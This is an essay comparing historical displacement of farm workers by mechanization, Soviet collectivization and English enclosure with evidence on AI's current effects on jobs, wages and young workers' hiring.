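The number of southern sharecroppers fell from 776,000 in 1930 to 121,000 in 1959, for several reasons. Better jobs drew workers off farms, most strongly before 1930 and during World War II. Government payments pushed people out in the 1930s, and the mechanical cotton picker finished the process. The claim that farm workers "moved into better jobs" leaves out those who were pushed out.

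### The tomato harvester and the missing compensation

Economists often judge a change worthwhile if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The California tomato harvester is the standard example of a machine that passed this test even though the winners paid the losers nothing.

A plant breeder and an engineer at the University of California, Davis, developed a tomato harvester and a tough-skinned tomato to go with it. By 1967, machines harvested about 80 percent of the state's acreage of tomatoes for canning. *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare* (Schmitz and Seckler, 1970) estimated that society's gross return on the research and development was around 1,000 percent. The return would still have been very high if the displaced pickers had been compensated for their lost wages. Schmitz and Seckler write that nobody demanded compensation because the pickers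 had no organization, and they received none.

Farm workers had been in a weak position for decades. The Henry Ford's *Contradictory Impacts* describes how lobbyists for growers and food processors persuaded the government in the 1930s to leave farm workers out of new rules on minimum wages, maximum hours and workers' compensation.

The pickers' losses are harder to measure than Schmitz and Seckler's result suggests. Growers had relied heavily on braceros, who lost their jobs when the law changed and the government sent them home, before most growers bought the machine. Charlton, Hill and Taylor (2022), in *Automation and social impacts*, also cite later research that found enough new work in canneries and related businesses to offset much, and perhaps all, of the loss in the fields. They add that the new jobs needed different skills and did not appear immediately, so, as in British bootmaking,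 many may have gone to other people.

Farm workers eventually organized. *No Hands Touch the Land*, by Science for the People, reports that a spokesman for the United Farm Workers union asked California legislators to halt research on labor-saving machines until the state had studied its effects and arranged to compensate displaced workers. A university vice president admitted that none of the university's 1,500 agricultural scientists was studying how its research affected workers. Science for the People also reports a lawsuit on behalf of farm workers to stop the university from spending public money on research that would reduce their jobs.

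Paying compensation would have been difficult even if the money had been available. *Labor Displacement and Public Policy* points out that about 700,000 people did farm work for pay in California each year, but most did it for fewer than ten days. Leaving out these casual workers would exclude most of the workforce, while including them would let people pick tomatoes for a few days just to qualify. The same problem might arise in compensating freelance translators and illustrators for work lost to AI, since many have several clients and other income.

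Charlton and colleagues think the effect of automation on workers depends on why it happens. Machines are unlikely to cause unemployment if farmers buy them because workers are scarce and wages are rising. But if a government subsidizes machines while plenty of people want the work, unemployment may rise and wages may fall or stagnate. The tomato harvester doesn't fit neatly into either case. The university developed it with public support while braceros were plentiful, but growers bought it after the braceros were gone.

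### The young who left and the adults who lost their places

National totals for farm employment don't distinguish between people who left for better work and people who were forced out. A farmer's daughter who became a typist at eighteen and a sharecropper who lost the land he farmed at forty-five each reduced the total by one. The change was probably an improvement for her, but he might never have earned as much again. Some simple arithmetic helps separate the two groups.

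Suppose people work for 45 years and farm workers' ages are evenly spread. If no young people enter farming, retirement alone shrinks the workforce by 44 percent in twenty years and by two-thirds in thirty. Farm employment fell by only 24 percent between 1910 and 1940, so in principle nobody had to leave in mid-career. It fell by 54 percent between 1940 and 1960, so even if no young people had entered farming, about a tenth of the workers of 1940 would have had to leave or die before retirement. Some young people did enter, so the true number was higher.

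Whole families left farming after the war. Olmstead and Rhode count more than 15 million people who left the farm sector between 1945 and 1960, almost as many as the 16 million still living on farms in 1960. They emphasize that other jobs drew away farmers and "especially their children". The ages of farm operators support this, since the share under 35 fell from 29 percent in 1910 to 8 percent in 1997.

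Older farmers could often stay on their farms and work less land, or take a job in town and farm in the evenings. They avoided unemployment, but many earned little from their land. In 1988 almost half of American farms sold less than $10,000 worth of produce, and as a group these farms lost money, so their families lived on other income.

Black tenants had the least choice. Nonwhite tenants, most of them Black southerners, ran 718,000 farms in 1920, 521,000 in 1940 and 86,000 in 1959. By the same arithmetic, retirement could explain a fall of about 42 percent between 1940 and 1959, but the actual fall was 83 percent. Few former tenants could have become landowners, because the total number of nonwhite farm operators in the South was also falling quickly. At least two in five of the 1940 tenants must have given up or lost their tenancies in mid-career.

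Some of the tenants were glad to go. Black workers in the South faced violence and had almost no political rights, and those who went north usually earned more. But a tenant who ended up better off in Detroit could still have been forced out of his home and livelihood. What happened to these tenants is hard to see in the census, which counted each sharecropper's plot as a separate farm. When a planter evicted ten families and worked the land with a tractor, the census recorded the loss of ten small farms.

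### How other work absorbed them

The decline was gradual even in its fastest phase. Between 1940 and 1960, farming lost about 240,000 workers a year, or 0.4 percent of the country's workforce. A decline of the same size in a single occupation would be much harder to absorb over three years than over twenty, because fewer workers would reach retirement and fewer young people would have time to choose other work.

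The workforce outside farming grew by 21 million in those twenty years, more than four times the number that farming lost. Cheaper food was part of the reason. In the nineteenth century many families spent as much as half their income on basic foods. As food took less of their pay, they could spend more on cars, furniture and medical care. This productivity effect created jobs because carmakers, shops and hospitals still needed large numbers of people. In the early 1930s they were not hiring, and the movement off the farms reversed.

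Many of the new jobs, especially in offices, required more education than farm work did. In the first decades of the twentieth century, towns and rural districts across the country built high schools and paid for them with local taxes. About 9 percent of eighteen-year-olds graduated in 1910 and about half did in 1940, according to the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz. A farmer's son with a diploma could apply to be a clerk or a salesman, or train as an electrician.

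The schools' role is easily overstated. They helped people who left farming, but they spread partly because office jobs already paid well. They mainly helped people who had not yet started work, since a 45-year-old tenant farmer with a family to support could not go back to school. The expansion was also weakest in the South, where states spent far less on schools for Black children than on schools for white children. The families that the mechanical cotton picker displaced were therefore among those whose children had the least chance of an office job.

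For someone starting a career today, the history of farming is encouraging if AI spreads over decades and some kinds of work that need people keep growing. It is much less encouraging for a 45-year-old translator or accountant. The high schools also worked because employers wanted the skills they taught, and kept wanting them for most of a graduate's working life. Schools preparing students for AI have to guess which skills employers will still pay for in 2060.

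## Soviet collectivization and English enclosure

Many Americans who left farming could choose when to go. Soviet peasants around 1930 and English villagers in the eighteenth century had much less choice, because governments took away the land and rights they lived on. People who worry about AI cite both cases to show that modernization can ruin a whole class of people. Both cases did bring ruin, but neither began with machines taking over workers' tasks.

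### Who compares AI to collectivization

Few people compare AI to Soviet collectivization. The best-known source that does is Acemoglu and Johnson's *Power and Progress*, which covers collectivization in a chapter on farming, alongside medieval mills, English enclosure and the cotton gin, which spread slavery across the American South. They argue that in each case a powerful group chose how to use new methods, called the result progress and left the people in the fields no better off. With AI, they write, the future begins to look "disconcertingly like our agricultural past".

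The comparison has also come up on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of AI. Commenters argued about what a ruler like Stalin or Mao might do with a superhuman AI, and focused more on power than on jobs.

Acemoglu and Johnson put the deaths at 4 to 9 million, close to what specialists estimate, but some of their history is imprecise. They describe the kulaks, whom Stalin set out to destroy, as "small-scale farmers". Nearly all Soviet peasants farmed on a small scale, and the kulaks were the better-off ones. They also say that Leon Trotsky called for forced collectivization in the early 1920s. Harrison (1996), in *Soviet Agriculture and Industrialisation*, describes a milder plan from Trotsky's economic adviser, Yevgeny Preobrazhensky, who wanted to tax farm incomes and make peasants buy at high prices and sell at low ones.

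A bigger problem is that they present collectivization as a case of new machinery whose benefits went to the elite. They report that the work needed to grow a hectare of grain fell from 20.8 days in the 1920s to 10.6 in 1937, mainly because of tractors and combine harvesters. But by their own figures, farm output net of seed and animal feed fell by 21 percent between 1928 and 1932, so farming produced no gains for an elite to keep in the years that ruined the peasants.

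### From grain seizures to famine

In the mid-1920s Soviet peasants farmed their own land and sold what they could spare, under a compromise called the New Economic Policy (NEP). The government was investing heavily in industry and needed grain for factory workers and soldiers. But its factories made few of the goods peasants wanted, so peasants had little reason to sell. *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (Harrison, 2016) reports that in 1928 Stalin and other leaders went to the Urals and Siberia and took grain by force. The next year they extended the seizures to the whole country.

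Stalin then targeted the kulaks, partly because other peasants looked up to them. Under a decree of February 1930, officials confiscated their property and deported or imprisoned about 381,000 families, or up to two million people.

Meanwhile, officials were forcing everyone else into collective farms. The first Five-Year Plan, which the party approved in April 1929, aimed to bring in less than a fifth of peasant households by 1933. Stalin's government launched an all-out drive that December, and within three months more than half of peasant farms had joined. Peasants fought back. According to VoxEU, there were 1,300 riots in 1929 and more than 6,500 in March 1930 alone, with 1.4 million people taking part. The government retreated that month, resumed the drive in the autumn, and had about 90 percent of households in collective farms by 1936.

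The grain seizures also destroyed the herds. Officials took the grain that animals ate, so hungry peasants ate the remaining feed and then slaughtered the animals they could not keep alive. Without enough horses, farms fell behind on plowing and harvesting, and the 1932 harvest failed.

According to Harrison's figures, the state collected a little over 10 million tons of grain a year in the late 1920s, about a sixth of the harvest, and peasants kept more than 50 million. In 1931–32 it collected nearly 23 million tons, about 41 percent of a smaller harvest. That left peasants 33 million tons to feed their families and animals and provide the next year's seed.

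Famine followed, above all in Ukraine, the north Caucasus and Kazakhstan, where the formerly nomadic population lost the herds it lived on. Harrison's more recent estimate is about six million deaths. His earlier chapter gives a range from 4 or 5 million to 8 million, because nobody knows how many babies were born in 1932 and 1933. The total is near 8 million if the birth rate held up, since a great many infants must then have died within months, and much lower if the birth rate collapsed.

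A larger figure is sometimes cited in this context. *New Russian Economic History*, by Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich, counts 19.7 million victims of political executions, political imprisonment, deportation and famine under Stalin. That total covers his whole rule and includes many people who survived.

Bad weather contributed to the famine, but it cannot explain its scale. *Stalin's Famine* compares it with the Russian famine of 1891, which killed about half a million people. Farming methods were no worse in 1933 than in 1891, and the country was not at war.

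Historians disagree about what Stalin intended. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft stress his government's ignorance of farming and its excessive optimism. Ellman (2007), in *Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932–33 Revisited*, agrees that Stalin did not plan a famine when he began collectivization, but thinks his attitude had changed by 1933. The leadership was then planning to deport two million more people, at an estimated cost of 1.4 billion rubles, but cut the target to about 550,000. Ellman suggests that starvation served as a cheap substitute. In February 1933, Stalin applied Lenin's words "He who does not work, neither shall he eat" to collective farmers he considered idle. Ellman's evidence of hostility is strong, but he infers the link between the canceled deportations and the deaths from timing and cost.

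### Did tractors push the peasants out?

The displacement effect explains very little of Soviet collectivization. Soviet planners connected collective farms with machinery because the state wanted to control the tractors it paid for. But they also wanted to control food, and by late 1929 that mattered more to them. They forced peasants into collective farms long before they had enough tractors to equip the farms.

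The table shows the figures Stalin gave to a party congress in January 1934, when he had no reason to exaggerate the losses.

| Year | Horses (millions) | Tractors in farming | Tractor power (millions of horsepower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 34.0 | 34,900 | 0.4 |
| 1930 | 30.2 | 72,100 | 1.0 |
| 1931 | 26.2 | 125,300 | 1.9 |
| 1932 | 19.6 | 148,500 | 2.2 |
| 1933 | 16.6 | 204,100 | 3.1 |

Soviet farms lost 17.4 million horses in four years and gained tractors with about 2.7 million horsepower. They lost about three times as much power as they gained, even if each horse is counted as only half a horsepower to allow for horses too young to work and for the longer hours a tractor can work. American farmers mostly kept their draft animals until they had something better.

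Many Soviet tractors therefore replaced dead horses, at the state's expense. This is one reason Harrison thinks collectivization did little to pay for industry, although the villages suffered terribly and Stalin had called it a "tribute" from the countryside. The state collected more grain, but it had to supply machinery it could have used elsewhere and send some food back as famine relief. Peasants who still had something to sell could also charge very high prices on the free market.

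Tractors reduced the need for farm workers later in the 1930s, as Acemoglu and Johnson's figures on working days show. But most of the shift in national output from farming to industry had taken place by 1932. Tractors also helped the state watch the villages. The state kept the tractors at separate depots, which took part of the crop in payment and had political departments staffed by security officials.

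### The peasants' power to withhold food

One LessWrong commenter tried to explain why communist governments were especially brutal to peasants. A government can easily control a town by seizing the food supply and giving rations only to those who obey. Peasants grow their own food, so they can respond to high taxes and seizures by producing just enough for themselves. They are also spread over a huge area, which makes them hard to police. In a long standoff, the towns starve first. The commenter concluded that only extreme force could break the peasants' resistance, so the famines resulted more from the demands of holding power than from Stalin's or Mao's personal cruelty.

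The history supports much of this. In 1916 the Tsar's government set low prices and quotas for grain, and peasants refused to sell. The Bolsheviks seized grain after the revolution, so peasants planted less, and in 1921 Lenin gave up and let them trade. Harrison concludes that collectivization finally removed the peasants' power to withhold grain by giving the state first claim on the harvest. Peasants used to feed their families and then decide what to sell, but a collective farm had to deliver what the state demanded before its members shared whatever was left.

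The argument is wrong about the towns, where workers depended on the state for food but still had some influence because the state needed their work and feared their anger. Hungry workers and soldiers had helped to bring down two Russian governments in 1917, and Stalin remembered it. His security police reported on the mood in large factories and government offices, and when they found discontent he had extra supplies sent there, which nobody did for collective farmers.

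Most workers today are closer to the Soviet townspeople, since they buy their food with wages. If AI took their jobs and they lived on government payments, they would depend on the state even more, and the state would no longer need their work. This is a reasonable worry about political power, even without a ruler like Stalin.

Collectivization has a basic flaw as a comparison for job loss, though. Stalin's government squeezed the peasants because it needed the grain they produced, while the usual fear about AI is that employers will stop needing what workers produce. The analogy applies only when ordinary people have something a government wants badly enough to take by force. The loss of office jobs, such as a translator's, does not meet that condition.

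### Did forced industrialization pay?

Collectivization is also part of an older debate about whether a government can make a poor country rich by moving people quickly out of farming. VoxEU reports that about 30 percent of the Soviet labor force moved from farming to industry and services between 1928 and 1940. In the United States, farming's share of the workforce took more than fifty years to fall by that much.

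Robert Allen, whose work on British wages began the debate about Engels' pause, gives a more favorable account of Soviet economic gains. *Farm to Factory* (2003) argues that investment in heavy industry made the economy grow faster in the 1930s and left people better off, especially those who had moved from villages to cities. Allen thinks Russia would have remained backward without the revolution and the Five-Year Plans. But he does not defend collectivization, which he thinks did little for growth.

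Some evidence on health supports him. Russian life expectancy rose from about 30 years in 1897 to over 40 by 1940, and people were growing taller.

Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2013), in *Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?*, are much less impressed. They use a model of an economy with two sectors, farming and everything else, to compare the Soviet record with how Russia would have done if it had kept developing as it did under the Tsars.

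In an ideal market, workers would move from farms to factories until moving no longer raised their pay. In Tsarist Russia, town wages were about twice rural wages for decades, so something was keeping people on the land. Village rules may have made it hard to leave, or people may have lacked the skills for factory work. Economists call such a gap a wedge, and its size measures how strong the barrier is, even if nobody knows exactly what caused it. Cheremukhin and colleagues calculated wedges for labor, investment and the prices of goods for 1885 to 1913 and 1928 to 1940.

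They also measured total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. They then ran the model forward to 1940, assuming that the average Tsarist wedges had stayed in place and that productivity had kept growing at its old rate, to get a hypothetical Russia they could compare with the real one.

By this comparison, the average person in the imaginary Russia could have given up 24 percent of their consumption between 1928 and 1940 and been no worse off than under Stalin's policies. The estimate does not include terror or forced labor, and it treats everyone as one average consumer, although villagers bore most of the famine.

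Cheremukhin and colleagues explain in a footnote that 14 of the 24 points come from the Soviet Union having less capital in 1928 than the Tsarist trend implied. World war, revolution and civil war all came before then, so Stalin's policies after 1928 account for only about 10 points.

The long-run gains and losses are also more evenly balanced than the headline result suggests. For people after 1940, Cheremukhin and colleagues find a gain of about 16 percent, because Stalin's government had broken down barriers to investment and to leaving the farm. This estimate assumes that Germany never invaded and that productivity grew as fast as it had under the Tsars. For a person born in 1928, the early losses outweighed the later gains, leaving them about 1 percent worse off.

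Any judgment of collectivization depends on how Russia's economy would otherwise have developed. Allen thinks growth based on wheat exports would have ended. Cheremukhin and colleagues assume it would have continued, although grain prices collapsed in the Depression. They reply in VoxEU that in a market economy, cheap grain would have encouraged workers and investors to move into industry anyway. That is plausible, but their benchmark does not show it, because it keeps the barriers to that move at Tsarist levels.

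They also compared the Soviet Union with Japan, which had similar incomes and similar barriers before 1913. With Japan's policies, someone born in 1928 would have been about 31 percent better off than under Stalin.

The two sides agree about collectivization itself. In *What Did Stalinist Industrialization Accomplish?*, Sergei Guriev, who worked on the model, accepts Allen's view that collectivization was very harmful and that continuing NEP would have been much better. The evidence for NEP is more mixed. In the 2013 paper's cautious projection of NEP, people are about as well off as they were under Stalin. They are 20 percent better off only if productivity grows as it did in Japan.

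### Why so much change brought so little growth

Harrison finds that the Soviet economy changed faster than any market economy has in peacetime, yet it hardly grew while the change was fastest. Four-fifths of the rise in income per head between 1913 and 1940 came from 1934 to 1937, after the worst of the upheaval.

This is surprising, because moving people out of farming looked like an easy way to get rich. Guriev calculates the gain from figures for the start of the drive, when 87 percent of workers were in farming and produced 48 percent of output. If there are 100 workers and output is 100 units, each farm worker produces about 0.55 units and each of the 13 others produces 4. Moving 20 people from farms to other work loses 11 units and adds 80, so total output should rise by 69 percent.

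The calculation assumes that productivity stays the same in both sectors, but Cheremukhin and colleagues estimate that it fell by 19 percent in farming between 1928 and 1932 and by about a third in the rest of the economy by 1933. If output per worker fell by as much, moving the same 20 people would raise output by only about 18 percent.

Productivity fell on farms because villages had lost their horses and, with the deportation of the kulaks, some of their best farmers. It fell in industry because factories were taking in people who had never worked in one. The government was also arresting engineers and managers as saboteurs, beginning with a 1928 show trial over mines at Shakhty, and the remaining managers lost authority over their workers.

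Ordinary people also got little of the growth that did come. Output per head was 50 percent higher in 1940 than in 1913, but the share that households consumed fell from four-fifths to a little over half. Household consumption per head was therefore about the same in both years. The rest of the output in 1940 went to investment, the government and the armed forces.

Arguments about AI use arithmetic similar to Guriev's when they assume that displaced workers will be as productive in growing occupations as the people already there. The Soviet experience is an extreme warning against that assumption, because the government arrested engineers, which few governments would do. But hurried retraining and crowded workplaces could cause a milder version of the same problem.

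### What enclosure did to English villages

English enclosure was slower and much less deadly than Soviet collectivization. Before it, many villagers farmed scattered strips in large open fields and could graze a cow or gather firewood on land they did not own. An enclosure act turned a parish's shared land into separate private holdings. The larger landowners usually asked Parliament for the act, and commissioners then surveyed and divided the land. Villagers with a legal claim received a plot, though a small one might not be worth the cost of fencing. Those who had used the common only by custom often received nothing. Parliament passed about 5,200 of these acts between 1604 and 1914, most after 1750, and they covered about a fifth of England.

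Arthur Young, who had written about spinning on his tours of England, was at first a leading supporter of enclosure. In 1767 he dismissed its opponents as "contemptible cavillers". By 1800 he had seen the results and changed his mind. He still thought larger, separate fields were more efficient, but he wanted the poor to keep enough land for a cow. The Board of Agriculture, which employed him, did not welcome his new opinion.

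Historians still argue about whether enclosure made farming more productive. In *Enclosure and the Yeoman* (1992), Allen concluded that enclosure did little to raise output and mainly moved income from farmers to landlords. Acemoglu and Johnson take a similar view, reporting that on light soils and pasture, open-field yields were within 10 percent of those on enclosed land.

In 2022, Leander Heldring, James Robinson and Sebastian Vollmer found instead that enclosure raised crop yields significantly. They used a feature of parliamentary procedure to account for the possibility that landowners enclosed the most promising parishes first, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Their method is better suited to showing cause and effect, so the gains were probably real. They also found that enclosure made landholding more unequal, which few historians dispute.

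It is less certain that enclosure drove villagers into the factories. The historian J. D. Chambers argued in 1953 that enclosed villages kept growing because fencing, draining and more intensive farming required workers. Many people who lost the use of a common probably stayed in the countryside as laborers, now living entirely on wages. The pattern of the Swing riots suggests that this left them more vulnerable when farmers bought threshing machines.

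### Enclosure in arguments about AI

In *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, Williams (2026) compares common land to the articles, software and other writing that people share freely. AI companies train their models on this material and sell the results, which Williams regards as a new enclosure. He calls English enclosure theft, but admits that commoners were desperately poor before it and that some communities agreed to it.

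The comparison is weaker in that a villager could not graze a cow on a field someone else had fenced off, but anyone can still read an article after a company has trained a model on it. Williams answers that AI also damages the shared system by flooding it with low-quality material that volunteers and reviewers have to sort through. This is a serious concern about science and publishing, but it has little to do with whether AI will take people's jobs.

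A 2025 exchange on LessWrong dealt more directly with jobs and incomes. One commenter cited enclosure as proof that "we won't be fine", arguing that the English elite had deliberately impoverished most of the country to enrich itself. Another replied that England went on to lead the Industrial Revolution, which brought large and lasting gains to every social class, and that enclosure probably helped by making food more abundant.

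Both overstated the history. Parliament's enclosure acts covered about a fifth of England, and average real wages rose slowly in those decades, so enclosure did not impoverish most of the country. But large gains for ordinary workers came only after about 1830, too late for many villagers who had lost their commons. It is also hard to say how much of the later prosperity enclosure caused.

The first commenter conceded that life later improved for other people, but said that "we" in the claim meant only the people alive during the change. The second commenter replied that reforms like enclosure usually create more winners than losers. That is a fair way to judge a policy if the winners are people. The first commenter pointed out that the winners from AI might be a trillion AI systems and a handful of humans.

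A third participant observed that the argument had moved from machines turning on humanity to rich people using machines against everyone else. Enclosure is relevant only to the second danger. Landowners needed Parliament to cancel the villagers' rights, and Parliament could have insisted on better compensation, as Young eventually wanted. Most workers have no comparable right to their jobs, so an employer usually doesn't need a new law to replace them with AI.

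## How AI's effect on work compares with these cases

Employers rarely need a new law to replace workers with AI, but national employment figures do not yet show them doing so on a large scale. The newest evidence comes from the second half of 2026, almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This evidence helps test four conditions for applying the historical cases to AI: how many kinds of task AI can do, how fast it improves and spreads, whether new tasks appear that people do better, and who receives the income.

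### What AI can do, and how fast it is improving

The shearing frame did one job, and the first tractors could plow but not weed. AI already does parts of many jobs, mostly those that people do at a computer. The best-known measure of its progress is the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR hires skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. Each AI system then attempts the same tasks several times, and METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people needed. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time.

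A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the system works alone, since it usually finishes much faster. The system's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another. GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

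In March 2025, the best AI models could finish tasks that take a person about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with a new set of tasks, some much longer. By then the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of tasks they could finish was doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year.

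The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. Faisal notes that most of the human completion times in the new set of tasks are estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

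METR's tasks are also narrower than most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable kinds of work.

Models do worse when the work requires judgment. METR asked them to design tests of AI systems that its staff could use, and the staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models are improving at this too, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest ones. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at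 real work?* (2026).

The writer Ramez Naam thinks AI performs far worse on real work than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. The longest tasks AI could complete with an 80 percent success rate were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

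Part of that gap may arise because METR times newcomers to a project. An employee who already knows the project may need only a few minutes for the same task, so it would count as a short task if measured by that employee's time. Even so, an employer deciding whether to replace that employee has to compare the AI with someone who knows the project.

### How widely people use it

About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 percent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53 percent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16 percent used it daily.

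Tractors spread more slowly than AI. Sixteen years after the Farmall appeared, only 23 percent of American farms had a tractor. But a farmer who bought a tractor used it for much of the year's plowing, while a business can count as an AI user if a few employees draft emails with it. The adoption figures therefore show that AI has spread quickly, but they don't measure how much work it has taken over.

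### Fewer jobs for young workers

The most detailed evidence on employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks. They found no general loss of jobs. Employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after November 2022, and by about 4 percent even in the group whose tasks were easiest to automate.

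Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Between 2022 and 2026, their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of jobs and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). That shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

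This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose them. The decline in employment was concentrated in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help with their own work.

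Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from books, which is most of what a new graduate knows, and complements knowledge that comes with experience. They do not claim to have proved that AI caused the decline, but the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work.

Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for how many workers in each occupation have degrees halves the gap to about 9 points. Further adjustments for interest rates and remote work reduce it to 8 points, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have reduced demand for graduates, but AI could also have reduced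 it, and the adjustment would then remove part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree, which is evidence against education being the whole explanation.

Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but they had returned to about their earlier relative positions by November 2022. The sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. National surveys show the same pattern, but less strongly.

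Evidence from job advertisements and résumés points the same way. In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that firms that had advertised for people to bring generative AI into their operations then hired fewer junior workers than other firms did. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to change their staffing anyway. Vacancy counts have also become less reliable, because AI makes it easier for employers to post jobs they have little intention of filling.

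Other researchers find little or no effect. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25. Unemployment in this group always rises in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so Fairlie and Wu compared June to August 2026 with earlier summers. They found no unusual jump, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change the result.

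A young person who cannot get a job as a programmer may take one in a shop, which lowers employment in programming without raising unemployment. *Graduating into Disruption*, a Census Bureau working paper (2026), supports this explanation. It reports that new graduates from the majors most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first and earned 13 percent less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. An effect on some majors can also be hard to detect in a survey of all graduates.

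The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, has tracked the whole labor market. Its first analysis, in October 2025, compared how quickly the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how quickly it changed after computers and the internet arrived. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early internet years, but the change had begun before ChatGPT. An analysis on October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is compatible with the payroll results, since workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample and even a large change among them hardly changes the total.

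### New tasks, and whether people will run out of them

Nobody has a good count of the new tasks that AI has created. Growing employment among experienced workers who use AI is encouraging, but it may reflect more demand for their old tasks (the productivity effect) rather than new tasks (the reinstatement effect). The payroll study assigns every job to an occupation on a government list from 2010, so it could not easily detect new kinds of work. For example, a person hired to check the work of AI systems would appear under an older title.

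*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, examines how automation could affect wages in the long run. It divides human work into tasks that range from simple to complex and assumes that machines take over the simple ones first. Wages then depend on how fast automation reduces the number of tasks left to people, compared with how fast investment adds machines that make those remaining tasks more valuable.

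To see how the race works, suppose an office makes a product in ten steps, from easiest to hardest, and sells it for $1,000. Each of its 100 workers does one step a day, so the office finishes ten products a day and can pay each worker $100 if it has no other costs.

The office then gets 200 machines. Each also does one step a day, but can do only the six easiest steps. All the workers move to the four hardest steps, and output rises to 25 products. The office has more machines than it can use, so another machine would add nothing, while another worker would add $250 a day. Competition for workers can therefore push pay up to $250 a day.

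Next, a software update lets the same machines do nine steps. The office now makes 30 products and needs only 30 workers for the hardest step. The other 70 do easier steps that the machines can also do, so another worker adds only as much as another machine would, $100 a day, and pay falls to that level. Korinek and Suh warn that pay can fall this way when automation gets ahead of investment, even though people are still better at some tasks.

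Pay recovers if the office buys more machines. With 1,000 machines, all 100 workers can do the hardest step, output reaches 100 products, and each worker can earn up to $1,000. If machines can then do the tenth step too, pay drops back to $100, and buying more machines no longer raises it. The horse comparison raises the question of whether people could live on that pay.

If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of the valuable work is among the most complex ones, people can keep moving to harder tasks and wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. Korinek and Suh simulate versions of this second case in which machines can do every human task after 20 years and after five.

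One reason to expect a limit is that the brain is finite, so there must be some hardest task that people can do. But earlier generations could not have named most of the tasks people do today. People could also keep some work that machines could do, either by law or because customers prefer a person. METR's results show AI doing longer tasks, but they don't show how much valuable work is harder than anything in the tests, so they don't settle the matter.

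### Who receives the income

The US labor share was falling long before generative AI. In businesses outside farming, it fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to 57 percent in 2016 and about 54 percent by late 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. Most of the decline since 2000 came before ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain it, and nobody has reliably separated AI's effect on the rest from that of other causes.

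Studies disagree about whether AI has affected pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), by two economists at the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of what people ask Anthropic's model Claude to do. It reports a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations after 2023, and no detectable effect on employment. The Stanford payroll study instead found that employers adjusted the number of young workers but not base pay.

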